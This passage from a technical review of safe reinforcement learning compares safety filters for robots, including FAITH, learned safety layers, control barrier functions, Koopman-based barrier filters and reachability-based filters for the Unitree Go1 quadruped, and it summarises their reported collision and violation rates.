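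A filter that keeps learning can become less reliable as the task policy improves. The robot gets into danger less often, so recent data contain fewer examples of unsafe actions, and a critic trained only on those data could stop recognizing them. FAITH therefore stores its experience in a large buffer that retains old unsafe transitions and others from near the boundary. The task policy learns only from fresh data, while the critic, the backup policy and the filter learn from the whole buffer.

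This is a sensible precaution, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of discarding the old transitions. They did test the effect of removing another source of data. FAITH sometimes gives the backup policy control during training, so that the critic learns from the actual results of that policy's actions. Without these runs, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 84% on a simple test problem, with large differences between seeds, and to 98% on a version of the Circle task. Old transitions also describe the old dynamics, so a filter that retains them may need a way to identify which ones still apply after a change.

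In the humanoid walking task, where FAITH was almost always safe, the policy without a filter stayed out of the protected region in only 80% of episodes. With a push at the start of each episode, the robot stayed out in 22% of episodes without a filter and 85% with FAITH. The robot often avoided the region by letting itself fall away from it, which reduced its return by about a third. The experiment did not count falls as unsafe, because the aim was to protect a person standing nearby.

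### When the reward lies behind a gap in the filter

If the filter wrongly passes some dangerous actions and these earn more reward, training should favour them. This happens in FAITH's simple test problem. A point moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1. It must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies behind several filters and measured safety on runs that started from states where staying safe was possible.

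| Filter during training | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH, learning with the policy | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH, frozen, with a new policy | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| Simplified barrier, gain 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| FAITH, a quarter of the safety weight λ | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Simplified barrier, gain 3 | −187.5 | 0% |

The simplified barrier ignores the acceleration limit and allows a speed towards the boundary of up to the gain times the remaining distance. At a distance of 1, a gain of 3 permits a speed of 3, but full braking can stop the point in time only from a speed of about 1.4 or less. The policy using this filter violated the constraint in every run and earned more than the best safe controller, whose return was −219.4. A return above the safe optimum can only come from violations, so an unexpectedly high return is a reason to inspect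 the filter.

These failures involve wide gaps between the policy and its reward. Any policy good at earning the reward would pass through them, so the result does not show that training leads policies to rare errors in an otherwise accurate critic. The frozen FAITH filter is a better test of that. A new policy trained behind it remained safe in 99.98% of runs here and in all runs on the Circle task. However, the new policy had the same reward as the policy originally trained with the filter, and a different reward could lead it to states where the critic had less data.

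There are statistical reasons to expect such errors to matter. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost critics' estimates with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. In both CPO and a method with an adaptive penalty, the critics consistently underestimated the costs. When a policy violates its limit, training moves it towards actions with a low estimated cost. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be below the true value, so dangerous actions with high rewards can look safe.

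Gao and colleagues studied single policies without a filter, so applying their result to filters is an inference. A simple example shows how a similar effect could arise. Suppose the filter accepts actions with an estimated risk of up to 10%, every fast action has a true risk of 12%, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 percentage points too high or too low. Each fast action then has a 50% chance of passing. If the policy can try ten fast actions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. A frozen critic never corrects that error, so the policy can use it every time it returns to the same state. The real effect is smaller than in this example because a neural network's errors are usually similar for similar actions. FAITH's critic could also be prone to underestimating harm, because it takes the lowest estimate over the next actions.

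One of FAITH's comparisons is consistent with this concern. Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a search that looked through 1,025 random actions and, among those the critic accepted, picked the one closest to the policy's proposal. With the same policy and critic, safe runs on the Circle task dropped from 100% to 97%. Such a search tends to return actions at the edge of what the critic accepts, where a small error is enough to make them unsafe. The drop could also have happened because the policy had learned to work with a different filter.

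In the touchdown game, the policy that trained for a long time behind the frozen filter played 90% of its games safely, within the 84% to 92% range of policies that were given the filter only at the end. In the attacking and defending version it was clearly safer, at 88% against 69% to 77%. This suggests that long training behind a frozen filter doesn't mainly teach a policy to find the filter's errors, which should have made it less safe than the others.

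The results probably differ from those for the point on a line because the point could collect more reward by crossing the boundary. In the touchdown game a violation loses the game, and in Oh and colleagues' tests it ends the episode, so a policy that finds a gap also learns that using it lowers its return. A result from FAITH fits this explanation. Weakening its filter to a quarter of the usual safety weight left 95% of runs on the Circle task safe and brought no extra return, while for the point almost every run became unsafe.

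A more direct test would be to freeze the filter and save copies of the task policy throughout training. Researchers could place each copy in the same set of states, let the filter judge its proposed actions, and simulate whether the fallback could still save the system after each accepted action. If the filter accepted more unrecoverable actions from later copies in those same states, training would be pushing the policy toward actions that the critic misjudges. An increase only in the states that later copies reach on their own would suggest poor coverage, which more data from those states could fix.

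## Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A recovery policy discards the whole proposed action, even if only part of it is dangerous. A robot driving diagonally towards a wall has to slow its approach, but it could keep moving along the wall. *Action projection* keeps the harmless part by executing the permitted action closest to the proposal. To find that action quickly, the filter needs a simple description of which actions are permitted. Researchers have obtained such descriptions by learning how actions change a measured quantity, and by using control barrier functions.

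### A safety layer learned from random actions

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted to use reinforcement learning on equipment such as data-centre cooling systems. Operators often have records of the equipment's temperatures and pressures but cannot mathematically describe the people or software that controlled it. The paper's *safety layer* needs only single steps from such records, each with a state, an action and the next value of the quantity to be limited.

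Let c(s) be that quantity and C its upper limit. The layer predicts the next value as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

The vector g(s) has one entry for each component of the action a, giving the change in c per unit of that component. A small neural network computes g(s) from the state. The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action, which makes the correction easy. The layer solves a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

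minimise ½‖a − a_task‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C.

With many constraints, this usually takes an iterative solver. If at most one constraint is active, meaning that it actually restricts the choice, the solution is

λ = max{0, (c(s) + g(s)ᵀa_task − C) / ‖g(s)‖²} and a = a_task − λg(s).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. The formula moves the action in the direction that lowers c fastest, just far enough to bring the prediction down to the limit. With several constraints, the layer computes λ for each and applies the correction with the largest λ.

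Suppose a robot near a wall is at 0.85 m and must not pass 0.9 m. Its action is a pair of speeds, the first towards the wall and the second along it. If each action lasts a tenth of a second, g = (0.1, 0). The task policy proposes (1, 0.5), which would take the robot to 0.95 m, 0.05 m past the limit. So λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the corrected action is (0.5, 0.5). This halves the robot's speed towards the wall and leaves its speed along the wall unchanged.

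Assuming that only one constraint is active suits a robot among separate obstacles, because usually only the nearest obstacle matters. In a corner, a correction for one wall could push the robot towards the other. Dalal and colleagues did not see this problem in their tests. If it arises, they suggest treating the smaller of the two distances as a single quantity.

### Four tasks without a violation

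Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a target while staying within a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it controls the thrust of a spaceship that must reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. For each task, they recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained the prediction model on them. They then froze the model because further training brought no benefit. The layer corrected the task policy's actions while the policy learned with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

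None of the ten runs on any task violated a constraint with the layer, while many episodes without it ended in violations. A penalty for approaching the boundary did not solve the problem at any of the six distances tested. On the spaceship tasks, only the policies with the layer learned to reach the target, because crashes kept ending the other policies' episodes before they earned any reward.

The count covers one test episode after each training episode. It leaves out the random-action recordings, in which an episode ended whenever the ball or spaceship crossed a limit. Each limit was also inside the real boundary, 0.1 from the edge of the ball's unit-sized region and 0.05 from the walls of the spaceship's 1-unit-wide corridor. The spaceship probably depended on this gap, which gave the layer time to respond to movement that its formula could not represent. With zero thrust, the formula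 predicts no change in c, although a moving spaceship keeps coasting towards the wall.

### Violations that one step cannot avert

A year earlier, *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) gave an example of an action that is safe for one step but leads to a state with no safe action. The car approaching a wall shows the same problem. Suppose a filter checks only whether the car will hit the wall within the next tenth of a second. At 10 m/s and 1.5 m from the wall, the filter lets the car hold its speed, because 0.5 m will remain. In the following tenth of a second, the car would cover 0.96 m even under full braking, so it hits the wall.

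Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that their goal may be unattainable in general. They limited their claim to physical systems in which changing one or a few actions is enough to stay safe, provided the limit leaves reasonable slack. For the car, a fixed gap would have to cover the stopping distance at its top speed of 20 m/s, which is 25 m on a dry road, so even a slow-moving car would have to stay 25 m from the wall.

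Independent tests were less favourable to the layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried it on six simulated tasks in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. A four-legged robot broke its speed limit on 12.7% of steps with the layer, compared with 95.3% for an unconstrained policy. But the layer barely helped on a navigation task with hazards, where 5.2% of steps were unsafe with it and 5.4% with the unconstrained policy. The researchers blame the linear approximation and the layer's short-sightedness. Their tests were also harder than the original ones, because the layer had to predict a signal that was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Unlike a distance, that signal gives no warning as the robot approaches a hazard.

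Correcting actions accurately is also difficult. In their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) object that linear dynamics and a safe action set with a flat boundary are unrealistic for most real systems. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested a safety layer pretrained on a million random steps in a pushing task. The layer did no better than the paper's own method on either reward or cost, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of training an accurate cost model.

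One response is to base the correction on a critic that predicts future costs. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) trains a second network to make the correction, much as FAITH does. The 2022 comparison introduced another method, which changes the action in small steps that lower the predicted cost. On the speed-limit task, this correction alone left 38.9% of steps unsafe, probably because the policy's proposals were too far from safe actions. Training the policy to lower its predicted cost, without the correction, left 5.1% unsafe, and combining the two left 0.6%. A correction that only searches near the proposal may therefore need a policy whose proposals are already close to safe actions, and further training for reward can move them away.

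### The control barrier function

A control barrier function can anticipate danger without a search over future actions. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a function h(x) of the state x that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. With u for the action, as is usual in control theory, the filter solves

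minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive rate per second, unrelated to the discount factor in earlier sections. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as well. If the condition always holds,

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt),

so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there. For many robots, ḣ is linear in the action, and with one constraint the correction has the same closed form as in the safety layer.

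The two filters are close relatives. If the filter acts at fixed intervals, the barrier condition becomes

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(present state),

with η between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 requires only that the next value be non-negative. With h = C − c, that is exactly the safety layer's constraint. A smaller η makes the filter respond earlier, but an early response is not enough if the brakes are too weak.

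The function must also be *valid*, meaning that in every state of the safe set, some available action satisfies the condition. For the car, the distance d to the wall is not valid. At 10 m/s and 5 m from the wall, d falls by 10 metres per second, but with γ = 1 the condition allows it to fall by only 5. Braking cannot change the speed instantly, so no action satisfies the condition.

The margin m = d − v²/(2b) from the first example is valid. If the car brakes at q metres per second squared, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 − q/b). Full braking makes this zero, so it always satisfies the condition while m is non-negative. The filter therefore requires

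q ≥ b(1 − γm/v).

The table gives the result for a car travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road, with b = 8 m/s² and γ = 1.

| Distance from the wall | Margin m | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 13.75 m | acceleration of at most 3 m/s² |
| 15 m | 8.75 m | braking of at least 1 m/s² |
| 10 m | 3.75 m | braking of at least 5 m/s² |
| 6.25 m | 0 m | full braking at 8 m/s² |

The filter evaluates only the present moment. It doesn't need to look ahead because the designer has already built the whole emergency stop into m. A larger γ makes the correction later and sharper. At 8 m from the wall, the filter requires braking at 6.6 m/s² with γ = 1, but only 1 m/s² with γ = 5.

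Many candidate functions are not valid. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing barrier functions while a robot runs, and distinguishes several kinds of faulty candidate. Some exclude every failure state but require actions that the robot cannot perform. Others can be enforced everywhere but count some failure states as safe, and still others are safe but needlessly restrictive. In the rain, the car's dry-road margin has the first fault, because it assumes braking that the tyres can no longer deliver. Neural networks trained to represent barrier functions, including some that take camera images as input, can have any of these faults.

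### Reinforcement learning behind a barrier filter

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies behind a barrier filter that had to learn the dynamics from data. They used a Koopman model, which converts the state into a longer list of features chosen so that the next features are approximately a linear function of the current features and the action. This model keeps the filter a small quadratic program, but its predictions contain errors, so the filter requires h to exceed its usual lower limit by a margin ρ.

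The researchers first chose the error margin ρ to cover 95% of the prediction errors in recordings made with one controller. Coverage was far lower for the policies that later emerged from training. On one drone task, the median was 31%, and in the worst cases it was only about 3%. The drone's physics had not changed, but the new policies took different actions, and coverage generally fell as those actions moved further from the original controller's. Training the task policy can therefore make a filter's error margin out of date even if the dynamics stay the same.

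The problem came from the recordings. The controller that produced them varied its actions only slightly at random, so the state almost completely determined the action. The fitting procedure could not separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action, and it gave one of the drone's four motors an effect in the wrong direction. More random variation raised median coverage on the drone tasks to between 88% and 96%. Enlarging the margin to fit the new policies without improving the model was a poor substitute, because the margin had to grow by a factor of 5 to 13 and then exceeded or used up much of what the motors could correct in one step.

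Dalal and colleagues had noticed something similar when they repeated one random action throughout each recorded episode. Their model predicted better than with a fresh random action at every step, but the safety layer worked less well. Low prediction error on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, unless the recordings contain a wide range of actions in similar states.

Kushwaha and Biron used the improved models to train SAC policies on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds per task and 50 test episodes per seed. They penalized corrections, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had. One comparison method used no filter and adjusted a penalty on violations during training. The table gives the share of episodes that violated a constraint covered by the filter, with the average return in brackets.

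| Task | SAC | SAC with adaptive penalty | SAC behind barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 32.4% (137) | 3.6% (136) | 0% (136) |
| Follow a path with the cart | 58.0% (141) | 9.6% (137) | 0% (136) |
| Hold a drone steady in 2D | 0% (218) | 0% (218) | 0% (218) |
| Fly a drone along a path in 2D | 39.2% (220) | 0.8% (217) | 0% (214) |
| Hold a drone steady in 3D | 2.8% (222) | 0% (218) | 0% (223) |
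| Fly a drone along a path in 3D | 2.0% (212) | 0% (204) | 0% (213) |

The filter reduced return only slightly, but it prevented violations only of the constraints written into it. On the two 3D drone tasks, 6.3% and 12.6% of steps broke other limits, such as those on speed, about as many as without the filter. Adding the adaptive penalty for all constraints reduced these violations to 0%, and the filter still prevented violations of its own constraints. These results are for SAC policies after training. On the 2D path task, training with the filter still caused 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 24.5 for the adaptive penalty. PPO policies trained with the filter violated protected constraints in 6% of episodes on each of the 3D tasks.

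Without the penalty for corrections, 4 of 10 early cart runs behind the filter never learned their task. The cause was a severe form of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described. In one failed run, the filter turned 55% of the possible proposals into the same executed action, and the value estimates became almost identical across all actions. Adding a small penalty fixed all four runs.

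The penalty also affected what the policies learned. Even with the filter off, Kushwaha and Biron's policies were unsafe in an average of at most 2.1% of episodes on each drone task. Yang and colleagues report that a simulated point robot trained behind a barrier filter without such a penalty depended much more on the filter. It reached its goal in 98.8% of tests with the filter and 38.7% without it. When trained with their added safety reward, it reached its goal in 92.7% of tests without the filter.

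Filtering one step at a time was a weakness when a robot had to prepare before it could avoid a wall. In a narrow corridor, a simulated robot that could push only along its heading had to turn first, and the filter's barrier functions did not account for the turn. The robot was unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 67% for plain SAC and 16% for the adaptive penalty. A larger error margin did not help, because the filter already required corrections that the robot could not make in one step. On another task, where the robot circled inside a square, the same kind of filter prevented every violation.

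For their final guarantee, Kushwaha and Biron add a statistical test to the barrier condition. They freeze the policy and the filter, then run 300 new episodes. If at most eight are unsafe, they certify with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is no more than 5%. The test does not assume that the model is accurate, but any later update to the policy invalidates the certificate. A valid barrier function with an accurate model would also cover every later policy.

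### Why a constant drift is worse than a faster approach

Some model errors leave the barrier's guarantee intact. Let h be the distance to a limit in metres, and let the action u be the speed of approach. The filter assumes that ḣ = −u, so the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ γh.

Suppose the robot actually approaches at 1.5u. If the task policy always pushes as hard as the filter allows, then ḣ = −1.5γh and

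h(t) = h(0)e^(−1.5γt).

The distance shrinks faster than intended but never crosses zero, because the error shrinks along with the permitted speed. If γ = 1 per second and the robot starts 2 m from the limit, it is 0.45 m away after one second instead of 0.74 m.

This result holds in continuous time. A filter that checked only once a second would leave the initial allowed speed in place for the whole first second, so the robot would travel 3 m and end up 1 m beyond the limit. With ten checks a second, the robot would cover 15% of the remaining distance in each interval and never reach the limit. For a robot whose action is its velocity, Yang and colleagues prove that the error from checking at intervals disappears as the intervals shrink.

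Now suppose the speed is correct but an unmodelled drift, such as wind, carries the robot towards the limit at 0.5 m/s. With γ = 1, a policy that keeps pushing gives

ḣ = −h − 0.5.

If the robot starts 2 m from the limit, it crosses it after about 1.6 seconds. The filter then commands it to reverse, but the robot keeps drifting forward until it is 0.5 m past the limit (h = −0.5). It stops there because the commanded reverse speed exactly cancels the drift. A robot that could not reverse would keep drifting.

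*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves in general that a sufficiently small error leaves the safe set intact if it vanishes at the boundary, but can push the system into a larger set if it persists there. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) shows how to bound the size of that larger set. It also gives an example of a system that satisfies the barrier condition with no control, yet is driven away from the safe set without limit by a constant disturbance of 1. Adding a control term keeps the system within 0.25 of the boundary.

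### The price of a known bound

If the designer knows that the drift never exceeds D, the filter can assume the worst case. It then requires −u − D ≥ −γh, or

u ≤ γh − D.

The subtracted D is the correction term. Tonkens and colleagues include its general form in their quadratic program, where the filter finds the disturbance within the known bounds that would lower h fastest and chooses an action that is safe against it. If the actual drift is δ, a policy that keeps pushing comes to rest at

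h = (D − δ)/γ.

The table gives these positions for γ = 1.

| Bound D used by the filter | No drift | Drift of 0.5 m/s | Drift of 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | at the limit | 0.5 m beyond | 0.8 m beyond |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m short | at the limit | 0.3 m beyond |
| 1 m/s | 1 m short | 0.5 m short | 0.2 m short |

With D = 0.5, the robot stays safe in the drift the designer planned for, but when there is no drift it stops half a metre short of where it could safely go. It also approaches at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, instead of 2 m/s.

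A larger γ reduces the unused space. With γ = 5, the calm-day gap is 0.1 m, but the filter allows 9.5 m/s at a distance of 2 m. A robot with momentum might not be able to slow down in time, which would make the barrier function invalid. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) lets the strength of a robustness term vary with h, which gives the designer finer control.

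A constant downward force of 3% of its weight caused Kushwaha and Biron's drone to violate none of the protected constraints, but making the drone 5% heavier caused it to fall below its minimum altitude in every 3D episode. The failures persisted when the researchers replaced the learned model with the exact physics of the original drone, so the learned model was not the cause. The extra weight used half of the spare thrust, and the error margin had not allowed for it.

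The researchers then selected larger margins by testing the filter in a mixture of conditions that included the heavier drone. This cut the share of unsafe episodes with the heavier drone from 100% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the policy. The average return across all conditions rose slightly because fewer flights failed. On a two-legged robot with a speed limit, larger margins reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 80% to 0.1%, but the return fell from 2,546 to 318 because the robot barely moved.

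## One filter for many walking controllers

A safety margin fixed in advance has to suit the worst conditions the designer expects, which is why Kushwaha and Biron's two-legged robot barely moved. Setting such a margin is harder for four-legged robots, because they may cross carpet, wet tiles and grass in one trip and engineers often retrain their controllers. A filter can go out of date because the surface changes or because the controller is retrained. Two filters built for the same robot, the Unitree Go1, help to tell these causes apart.

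### A safety value for one running policy

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ABS, a system for running the Go1 fast among obstacles. The robot reached 3.1 m/s. ABS has an agile policy that runs to a goal and has learned some collision avoidance, a recovery policy that changes the robot's velocity quickly, and a value network that determines which policy is in control. Another network converts depth-camera images into distances along 11 rays.

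The value network predicts what will happen if the agile policy keeps control. Apart from a discount very close to 1, it satisfies

V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } },

where s′ is the state that follows when the agile policy acts in s. The function ζ is positive in a collision and negative otherwise, and l is zero or negative once the robot is within half a metre of its goal. A value of zero or below therefore means that the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision on the way. He and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy.

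The recovery policy takes over when the value reaches −0.05. The system then searches for a velocity that would bring the value back below this threshold while moving the robot towards its goal. The value of each candidate velocity again predicts whether the agile policy would succeed if the robot were already moving at that velocity. Both the decision to intervene and the choice of recovery velocity therefore depend on the agile policy.

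In simulated runs among eight closely spaced obstacles, the filter cut collisions from 21.7% to 5.7%. It lowered the average speed of successful runs only from 2.39 to 2.08 m/s. The success rate hardly changed, because timeouts rose from 1% to 15% of runs.

He and colleagues also trained versions of the agile policy with different rewards for speed. Without a filter, the version trained with half the original speed reward collided in 15.5% of runs, and the version trained with double the reward collided in 26.1%, on the same robot and kind of course. A value network trained on the slower policy would probably underestimate the faster one's risk of collision. SQRL's critic has the same weakness because it also scores a particular policy's behaviour.

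Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, object that engineers have to retrain the safety part of ABS whenever they fine-tune the agile policy. They add that a mediocre policy can make the filter too cautious, because the filter treats a state as dangerous even if a better controller could escape from it. Both objections follow from the definition of the value, but neither team measured the effect by fine-tuning the agile policy and keeping the old value network. In the nearest test, He and colleagues used reach-avoid values to protect a slower policy, trained with an adaptive penalty for collisions. Collisions fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but successes also fell, from 77% to 70%. This would be good evidence of transfer if the values came from the original agile policy, but He and colleagues do not report whether they retrained the values.

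### The best control against the worst disturbance

Lin and colleagues' filter scores a state by what the best possible controller could do from there. Let l(x) now be the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that positive values are safe. Then

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) },

where u is the command, d is a disturbance within a stated bound, and x′ is the next state. The value is the closest the robot would come to an obstacle if it always chose the safest command and the disturbance always did the most harm. As with FAITH's critic, which has a similar form without the disturbance, fine-tuning the task policy does not change the correct value.

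*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time method for computing such values. It works backwards from V = l, the value for a robot with no time left to move. Each step adds a short interval in which both the command and the disturbance can act. Lin and colleagues stop at two seconds, when the values have almost stopped changing.

The angles and speeds of the Go1's 12 joints alone would make 24 state variables, far too many to solve for on a grid. Lin and colleagues therefore use a model with only three, the position (p_x, p_y) and the heading θ:

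ṗ_x = v cos θ + d_x, ṗ_y = v sin θ + d_y, θ̇ = ω + d_θ.

The command consists of a forward speed v of up to 2 m/s and a turning rate ω of up to 2 rad/s in either direction. The three disturbances d_x, d_y and d_θ represent all the model's errors, including those caused by a slippery floor or a walking controller that turns too slowly.

This model has no momentum, so it can stop instantly. With no disturbances, every position outside an obstacle is therefore safe, even for a robot running at a wall. Suppose the robot faces a long wall and drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s. The model cannot walk backwards, so it needs about 0.4 m of room to turn around before it can move away. If a disturbance also slows its turning by 1 radian per second, it needs about 0.85 m. A disturbance of 2 radians per second can cancel the turn completely, and then no distance keeps it safe indefinitely. The disturbance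 bounds therefore largely determine how cautious the filter is.

### Reading the surroundings and measuring the disturbance

Solving the equation for every new view of a room would take too long, so Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict the solution. They generated 1,000 maps with up to ten round obstacles each, chose random disturbance bounds of up to 1 m/s and 2 radians per second, and solved each case on a grid of 600,000 points. The network receives the robot's position and heading, the disturbance bounds, and 100 distances from a LiDAR (a laser scanner). Training it did not require a simulated quadruped or recordings of a controller.

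To allow for the network's errors, the filter intervenes when the predicted value is 0.49 m or less, instead of at zero. On maps held back from training, the network overestimated the value by more than 0.49 m at no more than 1% of points. Reducing that share to 0.1% would have required a margin of 0.99 m. These percentages apply to maps generated in the same way as the training maps and may not hold in a real building.

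The system compares the walking robot's position with the one the model would have predicted two seconds earlier from the commands. If the two are 0.6 m apart, the estimated disturbance is 0.3 m/s. The system collects these estimates over another two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound to the average plus two standard deviations.

This smoothing stops brief sensor errors from making the filter too cautious, but it also delays the response to a real change. If a robot that has followed its commands perfectly steps onto ice and starts sliding at 1 m/s, the formula gives a bound of only about 0.08 m/s after half a second and 0.36 m/s after one second. The bound reaches 0.96 m/s after two seconds.

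When the filter intervenes, it uses action projection to choose a command that keeps the value from decreasing, even under the worst disturbance within the bounds. If no such command exists, it allows the smallest violation it can find.

The filter is therefore less independent of the walking controller than of the planner. Fine-tuning the planner changes only the commands it proposes, but fine-tuning the walking controller changes how the robot responds to those commands, and so the dynamics the filter has to handle. If the controller starts to slide wide in turns, the effect on the filter is much like that of a more slippery floor. The network's prediction can stay accurate if the new tracking error remains within the range covered in training and the measured bound rises soon enough.

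### One network behind several controllers

In simulation, Lin and colleagues tested the filter with ABS's agile policy and two planners, one that avoids obstacles and one that heads straight for the goal. A learned walking policy carried out the planners' commands. The agile policy controls the joints directly, so when the filter intervened, control had to switch to a separate planner and ABS's recovery policy. Each entry covers 100 runs among four obstacles, with changed payloads and floor friction. Speeds are averages over successful runs.

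| Task policy | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: ABS | Collisions: new filter without disturbance estimate | Collisions: full new filter | Speed: no filter / full new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy | 25% | 20% | 35% | 9% | 2.10 / 1.22 m/s |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28% | – | 22% | 0% | 1.36 / 0.97 m/s |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | 80% | – | 79% | 8% | 1.70 / 1.04 m/s |

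Without the disturbance estimate, the filter was almost useless for the planner that ignores obstacles, though it was active 61% of the time. Even with no added payload and normal friction, this planner collided in 78% of runs with this version of the filter, 75% with no filter and 2% with the full filter. The simplified model is therefore inaccurate even under normal conditions. A likely reason is that it leaves out momentum, which keeps a real robot moving after a command to stop.

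ABS helped much less here than in He and colleagues' own tests. The obstacles may explain some of the difference, since He and colleagues trained with cylinders of 0.4 m radius and Lin and colleagues tested with radii from 0.1 to 1 m. Half of Lin and colleagues' tests used friction values between 1.25 and 1.5, above the 0.4 to 1.1 that He and colleagues list, although Lin and colleagues describe the payloads and friction as within the baselines' training range. The two simulators may define friction differently, but the comparison probably disadvantages ABS more than it appears to.

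On a real Go1, Lin and colleagues also tested Unitree's own walking controller, which plans its leg movements with a physical model. The robot had to cross a maze of round obstacles and walls, first on a normal floor and then with an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle. The table gives collisions in ten runs, first on the normal floor and then on oil.

| Controller | No filter | ABS | New filter |
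|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy | 1 / 9 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 1 |
| Avoiding planner, learned walking | 5 / 9 | – | 1 / 2 |
| Straight-line planner, learned walking | 10 / 10 | – | 0 / 2 |
| Avoiding planner, Unitree's walking | 5 / 10 | – | 0 / 1 |
| Straight-line planner, Unitree's walking | 10 / 10 | – | 0 / 3 |

The ABS results show the effect of changing only the environment. The value network was protecting the same policy that had supplied its training data, but collisions rose from one to eight on an oily floor. The robot drifted on the oil and ABS intervened too late.

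With the new filter, changing the controller mattered little on the normal floor, where the robot collided once in 50 runs, compared with 31 times without a filter. On oil, it collided 9 times in 50 runs, compared with 48 without a filter. The same network worked with all five combinations, but the slippery floor still raised the collision rate from 2% to 18%. One plausible cause is the delay in the disturbance estimate. Lin and colleagues list this delay among the ways the filter can fail, along with disturbances larger than the estimated bound and errors in the network.

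These experiments are good evidence that one filter can serve different controllers. They do not test a controller that keeps learning while the filter is in use. Such a controller might find commands that the network wrongly scores as safe.

Lin and colleagues also showed the robot walking on rough outdoor ground, recovering from a kick on a slippery floor, and avoiding a box that someone suddenly placed in its path. In another demonstration, a person repeatedly tried to steer it into a pillar and failed. The researchers do not report failure rates for these demonstrations.

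### What the caution costs

The new filter made the robot much slower. On the normal floor, the agile policy averaged 1.67 m/s without a filter, 1.59 m/s with ABS and 0.94 m/s with the new filter. ABS was active for 2% of the time and the new filter for 64%. A policy-dependent value has an advantage here because it can account for manoeuvres that the agile policy can perform at speed. The new filter assumes that the disturbance always acts in the worst direction, but the disturbance from a slippery floor rarely does.

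To get good performance in narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to remove the filter's 0.49 m margin and discard all LiDAR readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. They believe the second change was necessary because the training maps contained scattered obstacles but no walls. Delays and errors in estimating the robot's position can also look like large disturbances, which may make the robot stall in a crowded space.

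*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) reduces the danger from network errors. The value can never exceed the current distance to an obstacle, so Derajić computes that distance directly and trains the network to predict only how much to subtract from it. Because the network cannot output a negative correction, it cannot label a point inside a detected obstacle as safe, however large its error. It can still underestimate the room a robot needs to turn.

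The three-variable model also leaves out sideways steps, which a quadruped can take easily. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (MacLin, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that includes them, with a lower speed limit sideways than forwards. Across 50 simulated scenarios, it reached the goal 1.6 to 2.7 times faster than every alternative tested, including versions with simpler motion models. It also had the fewest collisions when obstacles were moving. The planner still needs extra clearance because it certifies the planned path, which the robot may not follow exactly.

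### Later tests of the simplified model

A filter can approve a safe plan that the legs then carry out badly. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) counted planned and actual violations separately for a simulated Go2, another Unitree quadruped. The floor was crowded with objects the robot must not step on, such as phones and cables. Two filters based on a simplified model, one using reachability and one using a barrier function, greatly reduced the planned violations. But the robot touched obstacles more often with them than with the paper's own filter, which simulates the whole body and changes where the feet land.

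The task suited a filter that controls footsteps, and the reachability filter was not Lin and colleagues' network. The result still shows a limit of the three-variable model, which cannot represent a foot landing on a cable. A filter that simulates the whole body depends on the walking policy because it predicts how that policy will respond, so the simulation must use the new weights after any fine-tuning. It also requires the obstacles' exact positions, which Shirwatkar and colleagues supplied.

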